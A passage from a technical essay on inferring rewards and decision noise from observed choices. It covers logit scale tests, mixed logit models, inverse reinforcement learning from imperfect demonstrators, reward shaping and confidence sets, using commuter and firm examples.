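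The slower responses also make it harder to infer the size of a reward from decision times. If higher stakes increased the drift as a larger value gap does, people would decide faster. Instead they took longer, as they would if they had moved their boundaries further apart. In the drift-diffusion model, a person who is right 73 per cent of the time and raises her boundary until she takes 40 per cent longer will improve only to 77 per cent. This resembles the small gains that Enke and colleagues found, although their problems were not simple choices between two options. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports a similar pattern in a learning task where people could lose 10 or 50 points for a mistake. They responded more slowly when more was at stake, but were no better at overcoming their tendency to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they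 expect a punishment.

Drift may therefore measure how easily a person can tell which option is better, rather than how much she would lose by choosing the wrong one. If so, decision times can be used to infer the absolute size of a reward only when the better option is easier to identify in choices where she has more to lose. An analyst who measures τ with payments of a few euros should also be cautious about using it for a decision worth thousands.

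*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) multiplied the hypothetical stakes in economic choices by 10, 100 and 1,000, and measured how closely each language model's choices fitted the maximisation of some utility function. Alibaba's Qwen model became substantially less consistent as the stakes rose, whereas an agent with a constant noise level τ would have become more consistent. Consistency did not change significantly between sampling temperatures of 0 and 1. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word, but an analyst can't read τ for the model's choices directly from it.

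## Comparing noise levels between people and kinds of feedback

An analyst who cannot measure the commuter's τ may still be able to compare it between settings. Suppose the analyst fits the commuter's real trips with τ = 1 and gets weights of (2, 1). Ten extra minutes then lower the log-odds of choosing a route by 2, and an extra euro of toll lowers them by 1. Fitting the commuter's survey choices between hypothetical routes in the same way gives (4, 2). Each pair of fitted weights is θ/τ. If the commuter answers the survey as though she had to drive the route she picks, θ is the same in both settings, so τ must be twice as high on the road as in the survey. Temperatures of 2 and 1 fit as well as 10 and 5, but the ratio is always 2.

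If the survey had given (4, 1), ten minutes would be worth €4 to the commuter in the survey but €2 on the road. A difference in noise could not explain this, because τ does not affect the exchange rate between time and money. The noise ratio would then be unknown, because she might dislike delay twice as much in the survey and be equally noisy, or dislike tolls half as much and be half as noisy. Hess describes a similar pair of models for income, one in which richer travellers mind costs less and one in which they mind everything else more. An analyst can tell the two apart only by assuming that noise does not vary with income.

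Fitting N sources separately on K features gives NK weights. If the sources share a reward, K weights and N − 1 noise ratios are enough to determine all of them, which leaves (N − 1)(K − 1) independent constraints that the fitted weights could violate. With only one feature there are no such constraints, because any two positive numbers are proportional.

Proportional weights are less informative when they come from two different people. If A's fitted weights are (2, 1) and B's are (4, 2), B may be half as noisy as A, or may care twice as much about both time and money. An analyst who attributes the difference to noise has to assume that their rewards are equal in size. Robbins thought no observation could settle that kind of comparison.

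### The proportional-weights test

Estimates from real data are never exactly proportional, so the analyst needs to know how large a departure chance could produce. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for this. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (2017) describes the steps and applies the test to travel choices in Beijing. The analyst first fits each source separately and adds the two log-likelihoods. She then fits one set of weights to both sources together, after multiplying every feature in the second source by a trial number μ, and repeats this with other values of μ. The μ that fits best estimates the first source's τ divided by the second's. If the weights are proportional, twice the difference between the summed log-likelihood and the best joint log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution in large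 samples. For two sources and a plain logit model, the distribution has K − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the commuter answers two kinds of question, 100 times each in each setting:

| She chooses the route that is | Real trips | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| five minutes faster, with the same toll | 73 | 88 |
| €1 cheaper, and equally fast | 73 | 73 |

The separate fits give weights of about (2, 1) and (4, 1), with a total log-likelihood of −211.7. The best proportional fit has μ = 1.55 and a log-likelihood of −213.0. The test statistic is 2.7, below the usual 5 per cent threshold of 3.84, so the analyst cannot reject a shared reward even though the two estimated exchange rates differ by a factor of two. With 500 answers to each question and the same shares, the statistic would be 13.5, and she would reject a shared reward. Passing this test in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the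 reward is shared.

If the first test does not reject proportional weights, a second test compares the best-fitting μ with μ = 1, which means equal noise. If the commuter had picked the better route 88 times on each of the two survey questions, the estimate of μ would be 2.0, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.4 to 2.9. The test statistic for equal noise would be 14.6, so the analyst, still assuming a shared reward, could conclude that the survey answers were less noisy.

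When the first test fails, researchers usually give up on comparing noise. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* (2023) reports a statistic of 44.47 for choices made in South Africa and Zimbabwe, and models the two countries separately. Researchers can instead assume that only one weight is equal in both groups. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* (2020) does this for Scotland and Sweden, using the weight on the purpose of the research. The researchers chose that feature because its fitted weights did not differ significantly in a model with equal noise, but this choice favours the conclusion that noise is equal. If the fitted weights on minutes and tolls are (2, 1) in one group and (4, 1) in the other, the noise ratio is 1 when tolls are assumed to matter equally to both groups and 2 when minutes are.

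### Noise and taste in a varied population

The test compares a few known groups, but many surveys collect a handful of choices from each of several hundred people, who may differ in both noise and taste. Economists often fit such data with a mixed logit model, in which each person's fitted weights are a random draw from an estimated distribution.

In the 2000s, Louviere and others argued that much of the variation in fitted weights between people was due to differences in noise, which make all of a person's weights larger or smaller together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) introduced a model in which both the weights and the noise level can vary between people, and compared it with simpler models on ten data sets. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (Greene and Hensher, 2010) proposed a similar model.

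Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that these models cannot separate differences in people's noise levels from differences in how much they care. The logarithm of a fitted weight is log θ − log τ, where θ is the person's true weight and τ is their noise level. A person's fitted weights may all be larger because τ is low or because they care more about everything. A mixed logit model that lets the weights vary together across people already includes differences in noise, so adding a separate noise term only changes the shape of the weights' distribution.

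They illustrated this with 17,020 choices between two routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. When they gave the weights correlated normal distributions, adding random noise levels improved the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter. Earlier researchers would have taken this as evidence that people differ in noise. But a normal variable multiplied by a lognormal one has a more flexible shape than a normal variable alone, which could account for the better fit. Hess and Rose removed this difference by making everything lognormal, since the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal:

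| What varies between people | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes, independently | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Tastes, with correlation | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Tastes, independently, and noise | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Tastes, with correlation, and noise | 6 | −9,323.9 |

The two five-parameter models are equivalent apart from simulation error. One attributes the shared variation to people who dislike both delay and cost, and the other attributes it to noise. The six-parameter model has a ridge of parameter values that fit equally well, like the one for θ and τ. Its estimate of the spread in log τ was 0.12, compared with 1.86 in the model above it, although the fit hardly changed.

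*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) gives an example with energy-efficient appliances. Some buyers respond strongly to any incentive, which raises the correlation between the weights on rebates and on cheap loans. Others refuse to borrow and so prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in noise between buyers also raise it. An analyst who estimates a correlation of 0.3 can't tell how much each cause contributes.

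Modelling noise can still be practical because it leaves fewer parameters to estimate. With ten features, a full mixed logit model has 45 correlations to estimate, whereas the usual form of the model by Fiebig and colleagues has one. Hess and Train acknowledge that such restrictions can be reasonable, and cite tests on ten data sets that often did not reject them. But a restricted model can predict well even if its one parameter doesn't measure noise. According to Hess and Rose, Fiebig and colleagues concede that their model can be read as simply allowing more flexible distributions.

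The objection does not apply in the same way when the analyst ties noise to something observable, such as which of two surveys a person answered. Hess and Rose recommend either doing this or collecting other data that depend on noise, such as measures of how engaged people were. Decision times could also work, given the assumptions they require. Even then, the analyst may mistake a difference in taste between the groups for a difference in noise.

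### Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when several people demonstrate a task with different levels of skill. Treating all the demonstrations as one expert's work gives a reward that reflects their average behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called IRLEED that models two ways in which a demonstrator can fall short. Demonstrator i acts on a distorted reward with weights θ + ε_i, and chooses noisily with rationality coefficient β_i:

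π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s,a))

Here Q_i is the soft Q-function for the distorted reward. The vector ε_i is the demonstrator's bias, such as a belief that a robot should hurry when it should move gently. The parameter β_i measures the demonstrator's precision, which is low for someone with shaky hands.

The algorithm adjusts all the parameters to make the demonstrations more probable. For each demonstrator, it calculates the gap between the observed feature totals and the model's expected totals. It moves θ in the direction of the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by β_i, so precise demonstrators have more influence. It lowers β_i if the modelled demonstrator gets more perceived reward than the real one.

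However, demonstrator i's choices determine only the product β_i(θ + ε_i). For any θ, the analyst can set every β_i to 1 and choose biases that fit the demonstrations perfectly. If A's product is (2, 1) and B's is (4, 1), the true reward could be A's, with B biased, or B's, with A biased. Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that the likelihood even permits a shared reward of zero, with bias explaining all of each person's behaviour, and they add a penalty on large biases to discourage this.

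In the linear model, a penalty on squared biases does not fix the scale, for the same reason that a penalty on large weights does not. If the analyst also fixes the length of θ and makes the bias penalty very light, she gets a compromise between the demonstrators. A euro is worth 5 minutes to A and 2.5 minutes to B, and the compromise is 3.7 minutes, or 3.4 if she measures time in units of one minute instead of ten. The method can therefore reduce biases that differ from person to person, but it can't detect a bias that everyone shares.

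Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested IRLEED on simulated demonstrators in a grid, under 121 combinations of bias and precision. On average, its policies performed 30.3 per cent better than those from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treated all the demonstrations as expert. The gains were largest when demonstrators were precise but biased. The test favoured IRLEED, because the demonstrators followed the model it assumes and their biases averaged zero.

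In one setting of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the demonstrators were both biased and imprecise. IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, while a comparison method that was similar but lacked the bias and precision terms achieved 0.68 times. With clean demonstrations, the figures were 0.98 and 0.93. When expert demonstrations of two Atari games were combined with recordings of human players, IRLEED scored 17 per cent more on average than the comparison method. Adding the human data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. In a simulated hopping task, IRLEED beat the comparison method on mixed demonstrations but did worse than when it learned from the expert alone.

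These are good results for training a policy, which does not require knowing the reward's absolute size. They are much weaker evidence that IRLEED separates bias from noise correctly, because Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only in the grid.

### Noise that changes within one person

A person's noise can also change during a single session. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* (2014) divides a survey into three successive batches of questions and lets the noise differ between them. More noise towards the end suggests fatigue, and less suggests learning. The study uses the proportional-weights test to check whether preferences stayed the same. Most published studies of differences between people in health preferences did not control for differences in noise, according to a review cited in *Exploring the importance of controlling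 heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* (2022).

Noise may also depend on the situation. A driver might choose more carefully on familiar roads than in heavy traffic. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(−Σ β(s)c(s)), where c(s) is the cost of state s and the sum runs over the states visited.

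If β(s) and c(s) are both weighted sums of the same features, swapping their weights leaves every probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from one person's behaviour which function is the cost and which is the care she takes. Lerner's solution is to observe several people with the same cost function but different β functions, and to identify the cost as the factor they have in common. This works only if the functions have a restricted form. If β could be any positive function of the state, the analyst could double the cost of one state, halve everyone's β there, and fit the data equally well. Lerner reports recovering the correct parameters in a small simulated grid, but did not run the planned experiments with human data.

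### Attention to some features but not others

People may also attend to some features more than others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp( Σ β_j θ_j f_j )

where f_j is the trajectory's total for feature j. A β_j near 0 means that the person paid no attention to feature j, and a θ_j near 0 means that she doesn't care about it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases.

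This ambiguity is worse than the usual one because each feature now has its own unknown factor, so even the exchange rates between features cannot be recovered. If the commuter attends equally to time and tolls, her fitted weights of (2, 1) mean that a euro is worth 5 minutes to her. But she might attend to tolls only a quarter as much as to time, in which case her true weights could be (2, 4) and a euro would be worth 20 minutes.

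Suppose the analyst asks her to think about tolls, and her new choices give (2, 4). If her reward has not changed, her attention to tolls has quadrupled. If her reward may have changed, the request might instead have persuaded her that tolls matter more, and the analyst learns nothing about her attention. Even if the analyst assumes the same reward, the choices show only how much her attention changed. To recover the exchange rate, the analyst must also assume that she now attends to tolls as fully as to time.

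Merker and colleagues make both assumptions. Their method first looks for features that vary widely across the initial demonstrations, since people tend to keep steady the features they are attending to. It compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulations where a demonstrator either attends to that feature or ignores it. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When fitting the reward, the method uses one θ for all the demonstrations but two attention vectors. In the initial demonstrations, β is low for the neglected feature and high for the rest, and in the new ones the reverse is true. The researchers tuned the low and high values on simulated feedback.

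In simulations of a robot arm carrying coffee, the method started from ten demonstrations and requested up to five more. It generally recovered a better reward than a version that asked about random features, and came close to a version given the features the demonstrator had neglected.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. The robot gave no guidance, first showed what it had learned, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward, on a normalised scale, of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. This true reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned.

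Most of this advantage depended on the attention vectors, which the main analysis used only when the robot had named a feature. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, the result for named features fell to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they used the attention vectors in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The explanation still made people less consistent on features the robot had not named, as the model predicts when attention moves elsewhere.

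They also varied more on the feature the robot had named, which the model does not predict. Merker and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous request. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. An analyst who assumed that they all shared one reward would mistake this disagreement for inattention. The study did not test whether the robot could find a neglected feature in real demonstrations, because the researchers always supplied the correct one.

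## Describing all the rewards that fit the choices

In the earlier café example, an analyst who assumed a length for θ could work out both θ and τ, because one café had only a garden and another had only good coffee. Suppose the commuter instead chooses between a plain café and one that has both, and picks the second on 73.1 per cent of visits. Her log-odds are 1, so

θ₁ + θ₂ = τ

where θ₁ is her weight on a garden and θ₂ her weight on good coffee. She may care only about the garden, care only about the coffee, or like one and dislike the other. The rank condition fails, and more visits to the same two cafés won't repair it.

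The analyst can still describe the identified set, which contains all the parameter values that fit the true choice probabilities. This set shows the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. With finite data, sampling error adds to it.

### The shape of the set

With a linear reward, the choices give the equations Xθ = τy, where X contains the feature differences and y the log-odds. If the analyst knows τ, the solutions form an affine set, which is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. With τ = 1, the two cafés give the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. It passes through (1, 0) and (0, 1) and extends without limit, so (100, −99) also fits.

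If she doesn't know τ, the identified set is a cone of pairs (θ, τ), meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. When the rank condition holds, the cone is a single ray, and fixing the length of θ leaves one point. With the two cafés, the cone contains every θ whose weights have a positive sum, paired with a τ equal to that sum, so fixing the length of θ still leaves many points.

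For a length of 1, write θ as (cos φ, sin φ). Then τ = cos φ + sin φ, which is positive when φ lies between −45° and 135°. The slice is therefore an arc that covers half a circle:

| φ | Weight on a garden | Weight on good coffee | τ | Predicted share for a garden-only café over the plain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 0.87 | −0.50 | 0.37 | 91% |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 62% |
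| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 20% |

Fixing the length no longer determines τ, which can take any value above 0 and up to 1.41. Data on visits to a garden-only café would determine it, because each point on the arc predicts a different share of visits.

Evidence about the noise would also help. If the analyst knows that τ is at least 1, φ must lie between 0° and 90°, so neither weight is negative, and the predicted share for the garden-only café must lie between 50 and 73 per cent. Conversely, if she is sure that the commuter dislikes neither gardens nor good coffee, τ must be between 1 and 1.41.

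If she instead knows that τ is below 1, exactly one weight is negative, but she can't tell which, so the set consists of two separate arcs. Its midpoint, at 45°, fits the choices but contradicts what she knows about τ, so it would be a poor summary.

How much a bound on τ narrows the range of φ depends on the assumed length. With a length of 5, knowing that τ is at least 1 leaves φ anywhere between about −37° and 127°, so either weight could be negative.

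### Reward shaping

In a sequence of choices, an analyst who knows τ and has seen every action in every state still faces an ambiguity. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

If Q solves the soft Bellman equation for r, then Q(s,a) − h(s) solves it for r′. This shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the agent chooses exactly as before. Engineers call this kind of change reward shaping and use it to speed up learning. As Cao and colleagues recount, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it also preserves the optimal policies of agents who make no errors.

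For the commuter, let h be −20 at the junction and 0 elsewhere:

| | Old road | Each street | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Shaped reward | −30 | 0 | −30 |

Every route still totals −30, and with τ = 5 she still takes each one a third of the time. We can't tell from her choices whether she dislikes every part of the trip equally or hates the old road and doesn't mind the streets.

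Cao and colleagues count the degrees of freedom that the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy has only n(k − 1) independent entries. The remaining n degrees of freedom are the values of h. For a known τ, the identified set is again affine, and for an unknown τ it is again a cone.

The two rewards produce different choices once the roads lead somewhere new. Suppose roadworks divert motorway drivers to the junction on half of all mornings, and the commuter finds out only when she gets there. She will now take the old road on 91 per cent of mornings under the original reward, but on only 59 per cent under the shaped reward, because the diversion doesn't lower her reward when she doesn't mind the streets.

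Skalse and Abate also allow the reward to depend on the next state, which makes the ambiguity larger. If the commuter hates waiting at a closed level crossing, her choices reveal only her average reward across open and closed mornings. The analyst would need to know the two rewards separately to predict her choices if the crossing closed more often.

All of this assumes that the agent discounts exponentially, by the same γ at every step. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent who gets a reward of −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for the benefit one step later. Before joining, she values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she signs up.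 Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. They prove that the behaviour of such agents generally isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy. This is a more serious problem than shaping under exponential discounting, where every reward that fits at least gives the right optimal policy in the original environment.

### Anchor actions

The analyst can remove the freedom in h if she knows the reward of one action in every state. Call this the anchor action, J. In the formula that Cao and colleagues derived for all fitting rewards, v(s) is the unknown soft value of each state. For the anchor, the formula becomes

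v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = r(s,J) − τ log π(J|s)

She knows everything on the right, so she has one equation for each unknown v(s). With γ below 1, there is exactly one solution. She can then use v to calculate the rewards of all the other actions. Economists often choose an outside option, such as staying out of a market, and set its reward to 0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) generalises the method by fixing the average reward of a reference policy in each state.

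Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that any set of restrictions that produces a single reward is equivalent to fixing an anchor. An analyst who obtains a single reward without mentioning an anchor has therefore chosen one implicitly.

The anchor is risky because a wrong value fits the choices as well as the right one. Suppose a firm pays 10 to enter a market and recovers 8 by selling its equipment when it leaves, with γ = 0.9 and all amounts in units of τ. An analyst who gives every period outside the market a reward of 0 overlooks the resale value. To explain the same choices, she has to set the entry cost to 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 and the profit 0.8 too low in each period the firm stays. A subsidy that pays 20 per cent of the entry cost is worth 2 to the firm, but she would value it at 0.56.

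Ignoring a fixed operating cost causes the opposite error. If the firm also pays 1 in each period it stays in the market, but the analyst sets this cost to 0, she needs an entry cost of 19 and a resale value of 18 to fit the firm's choices. This is true even if she knows the firm's other profits and the reward of staying out. Her model then exaggerates the subsidy's effect.

The prediction can even have the wrong sign. When resale values change over time, a firm may enter in a slump because it expects to sell at a good price later. A model that leaves out resale can explain this entry only with a negative entry cost, which amounts to a bonus for entering. Cutting this "cost" by 20 per cent reduces the bonus, so the model predicts that the subsidy will discourage entry.

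Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar problem in a model of American farmland. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other land uses to zero, for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land sale prices as additional evidence and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero.

### Evidence that shrinks the set

A safer way to remove the ambiguity is to observe the commuter in a second environment where the reward is the same. If the roadworks begin and the commuter takes the old road on 91 per cent of mornings, the analyst can reject the shaped reward in the table. Each value of h at the junction implies a different share of mornings on the old road, so this one change is enough to determine h.

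In general, two environments give two expressions for the same reward:

τ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = τ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Each action in each state gives one equation, with only two unknowns per state. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ enough, whether in their transition probabilities or in the agents' discount factors. The data may come from two experts who share a reward or from one person before and after a change.

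*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to calculate whether two experts differ enough. The analyst puts the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ into a matrix, which must have rank 2n − 1 for n states. The rank is one short of 2n because of the added constant. In a simulated grid of 100 tiles, two experts were enough when their moves went astray at different rates, and also when only their discount factors differed.

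A deadline can replace the second environment. At the last step before it, the agent has no later choices to consider, so an analyst who knows what each final state is worth can infer differences in immediate reward directly from the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues prove that the analyst can then recover, up to a constant, a reward that stays the same over time, if the agent can reach every state and her actions vary enough in where they lead.

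Some ambiguities remain however many experts are observed. If the commuter dislikes rain equally on every road, her dislike never affects her choice, because she can't change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when the state includes a variable that, like the weather, evolves on its own. Their example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, the matrix for two firms had rank 552 instead of the required 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two firms were enough to recover it exactly.

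An analyst with only one environment can assume that the reward is simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that may change over time, which leaves a free number for every state at every step. One of its algorithms finds a reward that fits the policy and changes as few times as possible. It starts at the final step, extends a period of constant reward as far back as possible, and then starts another. A second method looks for rewards that use the fewest features.

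However, choosing the simplest reward assumes that the agent's true reward is simple, and several rewards may be equally simple. In the example of the two cafés, the simplest explanations are that the commuter cares only about gardens or only about good coffee, and both explanations are wrong if she likes gardens and good coffee.

Games add another ambiguity, because a player's choices depend on the average payoff over what a rival might do. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that changes in transition probabilities cannot remove it. The analyst has to see the player face different rival strategies. If payoffs can take any value, she needs at least

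(MB − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up

of them, where M is the number of states and B the number of actions open to the rival. With two states and two actions, that is three strategies. She also needs a second set of transition probabilities to deal with shaping.

Meeting these requirements may still leave the payoffs poorly measured. A rival who enters a market with probability 0.500, then 0.501, then 0.502 has used three different strategies, but we learn almost nothing about the payoffs from such small differences. Liu and Lin examined American Airlines' decisions on routes where it competes with Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the cases, so its behaviour varied little. Even the most precisely estimated effect of Southwest had an interval 52.7 log-odds units wide, whereas American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units.

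### Why the common scale remains

None of this evidence determines the scale. Multiplying τ, v₁ and v₂ by k in the equation for two environments multiplies both sides by k, so the equation still holds with the reward scaled by k. Each further environment adds equations with the same property. Assuming a simple reward doesn't help either, since scaling leaves a zero weight at zero and a constant reward constant.

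The theorems determine the reward "up to a constant" only because they assume that τ is known and equal across environments. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on error-free agents, where several environments determine the reward up to both a constant and a scale. Liu and Lin assume that the analyst knows the distribution of each player's private shocks, which fixes the scale. Shehab and colleagues set the weight on entropy to 1, and van der Laan and colleagues set τ = 1.

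If two experts have different temperatures, the equations may determine the ratio between them, as with the commuter's trips and survey answers, but never the two temperatures themselves. Setting the scale in euros still requires something like the known payments described earlier.

### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

An analyst often needs a prediction rather than the reward itself. She can test whether shaping matters by adding an arbitrary shaping term to her fitted reward and calculating the prediction again. Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive exact conditions for a wide range of changes, assuming a known discount factor and a known distribution of private shocks:

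| Change | Do all fitting rewards predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to some rewards | Yes |
| Removing an action | Yes |
| Changing a cost by a percentage | Usually not |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Usually not |
| Giving one group another group's rewards | Usually not |

If the analyst adds the same amount to two rewards that differ by a shaping term, they still differ by that term. A flat subsidy of 2 therefore has the same predicted effect on the firm whether its estimated entry cost is 10 or 2.8. The subsidy has to be in units of τ, so the analyst must first convert any amount in euros to those units.

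Removing an action doesn't change the shaping term for the others. If the city closes Station Street, both of the commuter's rewards predict that she will take the old road half the time. A percentage change rescales only part of the shaping term, so the data alone don't determine what would happen if the cost of replacing Harold Zurcher's bus engines rose by 10 per cent. Rust could answer such questions because he assumed that the replacement cost was the same at every mileage.

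The version of the farmland model with zero switching costs and the version that used land prices gave the same prediction of how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns. They gave different predictions, even in direction, of the effect of making it more expensive to replant crops, as a fertiliser tax would.

Rolland and colleagues give a similar condition for a new environment. Predictions are safe if watching an expert there would add nothing to what the analyst already knows about the reward. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. Observing four experts, each under a different wind pattern, was not enough to identify the true reward, but the reward fitted to their behaviour produced the optimal policy under a new pattern.

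The analyst can also compare policies without choosing a reward. Over a whole trip, a shaping term adds the same amount, −h at the starting state, to every policy's total, because the later terms cancel. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to show that the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities can replace the reward in such comparisons. In the earlier example with a 28-minute motorway, the commuter took the motorway on 42.7 per cent of mornings and each of the two 30-minute streets on 28.6 per cent. The logarithms are −0.85 and −1.25, a difference of 0.4. Multiplying by her τ of 5 gives the two minutes that the motorway saves. Without τ, the analyst would know only that the motorway is better by 0.4 units of noise. The method requires the same transition probabilities and discount factor for both policies.

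When the rewards that fit the choices give different predictions, the analyst can report the range of those predictions. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) calculates such ranges under mild assumptions, for example that entry costs are positive. For a single number, such as average welfare, the range is usually an interval. A computer finds its ends by searching for the lowest and highest values of that number across all rewards that fit the choices and satisfy the assumptions.

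Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the method to re-examine a 2007 study of export subsidies, which had concluded that, of three policies, subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising entry costs the lowest. They could drop several of the study's assumptions without changing this ranking. But the ranking does depend on the assumption that a firm recovers the same amount in every state when it stops exporting. Without that assumption, subsidising entry costs could give the highest net return.

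## Building a confidence set from a finite sample

An analyst has to estimate the choice probabilities from a sample. Suppose the commuter picks option A over option B in 731 of 1,000 choices. The estimated log-odds are 1.00 with a standard error of 0.071, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the value gap to τ runs from 0.86 to 1.14. If the analyst knows that τ lies between 0.5 and 2, the confidence set for the gap runs from 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.43 to 2 × 1.14 = 2.28.

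Some of this width comes from sampling and the rest from not knowing τ:

| Number of choices | Value gap if τ = 1 | Value gap if τ is between 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 0.43 to 2.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.49 to 2.03 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |

After 1,000 choices, the range in the last column is 1.85 wide, and it would still be 1.5 wide with unlimited data. The analyst would gain more by learning about τ than by collecting more choices. If she could narrow τ to between 0.8 and 1.25, she could use the same 1,000 choices to place the gap between 0.69 and 1.42, a range about 0.73 wide.

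### Keeping every reward that nearly fits

With several features, the analyst can build a confidence set from the equations Xθ = τy, where X contains the feature differences and y the log-odds. She estimates the choice probabilities from the observed frequencies and turns them into estimated log-odds ŷ. In a game she also has to estimate X, because it averages over the opponent's actions. Sampling error means that even the true parameters will not satisfy the estimated equations exactly, so she calculates a residual for each candidate pair,

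R(θ,τ) = ‖X̂θ − τŷ‖²

and keeps every pair for which R is at most some threshold κ. For the single choice above, θ is just the value gap and √R is |gap − 1.00 × τ|. If τ = 1, setting √κ = 0.14 gives the usual interval of 0.86 to 1.14.

If τ is unknown, this threshold admits pairs that fit badly. A gap of −1 with τ = 1 implies that the commuter picks A only 27 per cent of the time, and its √R is 2. A gap of −0.05 with τ = 0.05 implies the same choice probability, but its √R is 0.1, so it passes. Scaling any pair towards zero also shrinks its residual, so every pair passes once it is scaled down far enough. A normalisation such as a fixed length for θ prevents this.

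Large temperatures cause the opposite problem, because τ multiplies the error in ŷ. If the true gap and the true τ are both 10, the residual of the true pair is typically ten times as large as at τ = 1, and the pair would pass the same threshold in only about 16 per cent of samples. The analyst therefore needs an upper limit on τ and a threshold large enough for that limit. With a limit of 2, √κ has to be 0.28, which is too loose at low temperatures. At τ = 0.5 it admits gaps from 0.22 to 0.78, although the choices support only 0.43 to 0.57.

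When X is known, as it is for a lone commuter, dividing the residual by τ solves both problems. The quantity ‖Xθ/τ − ŷ‖ does not change when θ and τ are scaled by the same factor, and its sampling error does not grow with τ. In a game, X is estimated, and the error in X̂ is still multiplied by θ/τ, so the analyst needs to bound that ratio instead.

The same method works when the rank condition fails. Suppose the commuter choosing between a plain café and one with both a garden and good coffee picks the second on 731 of 1,000 visits. If θ has length 1, the pairs that fit the true probabilities form an arc covering half a circle, and the confidence set is a band around this arc. Where the two weights are equal, τ can be anything from 1.24 to 1.64. With 100,000 visits, that range would narrow to between 1.39 and 1.43, but the band would still follow the whole arc however many visits were observed.

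### Guarantees when the temperature is known

Liao and colleagues prove guarantees for confidence sets in zero-sum games where both players choose by softmax and the analyst knows τ. They require ‖θ‖² to be at most M because the identified set would otherwise be unbounded whenever the rank condition failed.

Their threshold follows from a short calculation. Any θ in the identified set satisfies Xθ = τy, so

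X̂θ − τŷ = (X̂ − X)θ − τ(ŷ − y)

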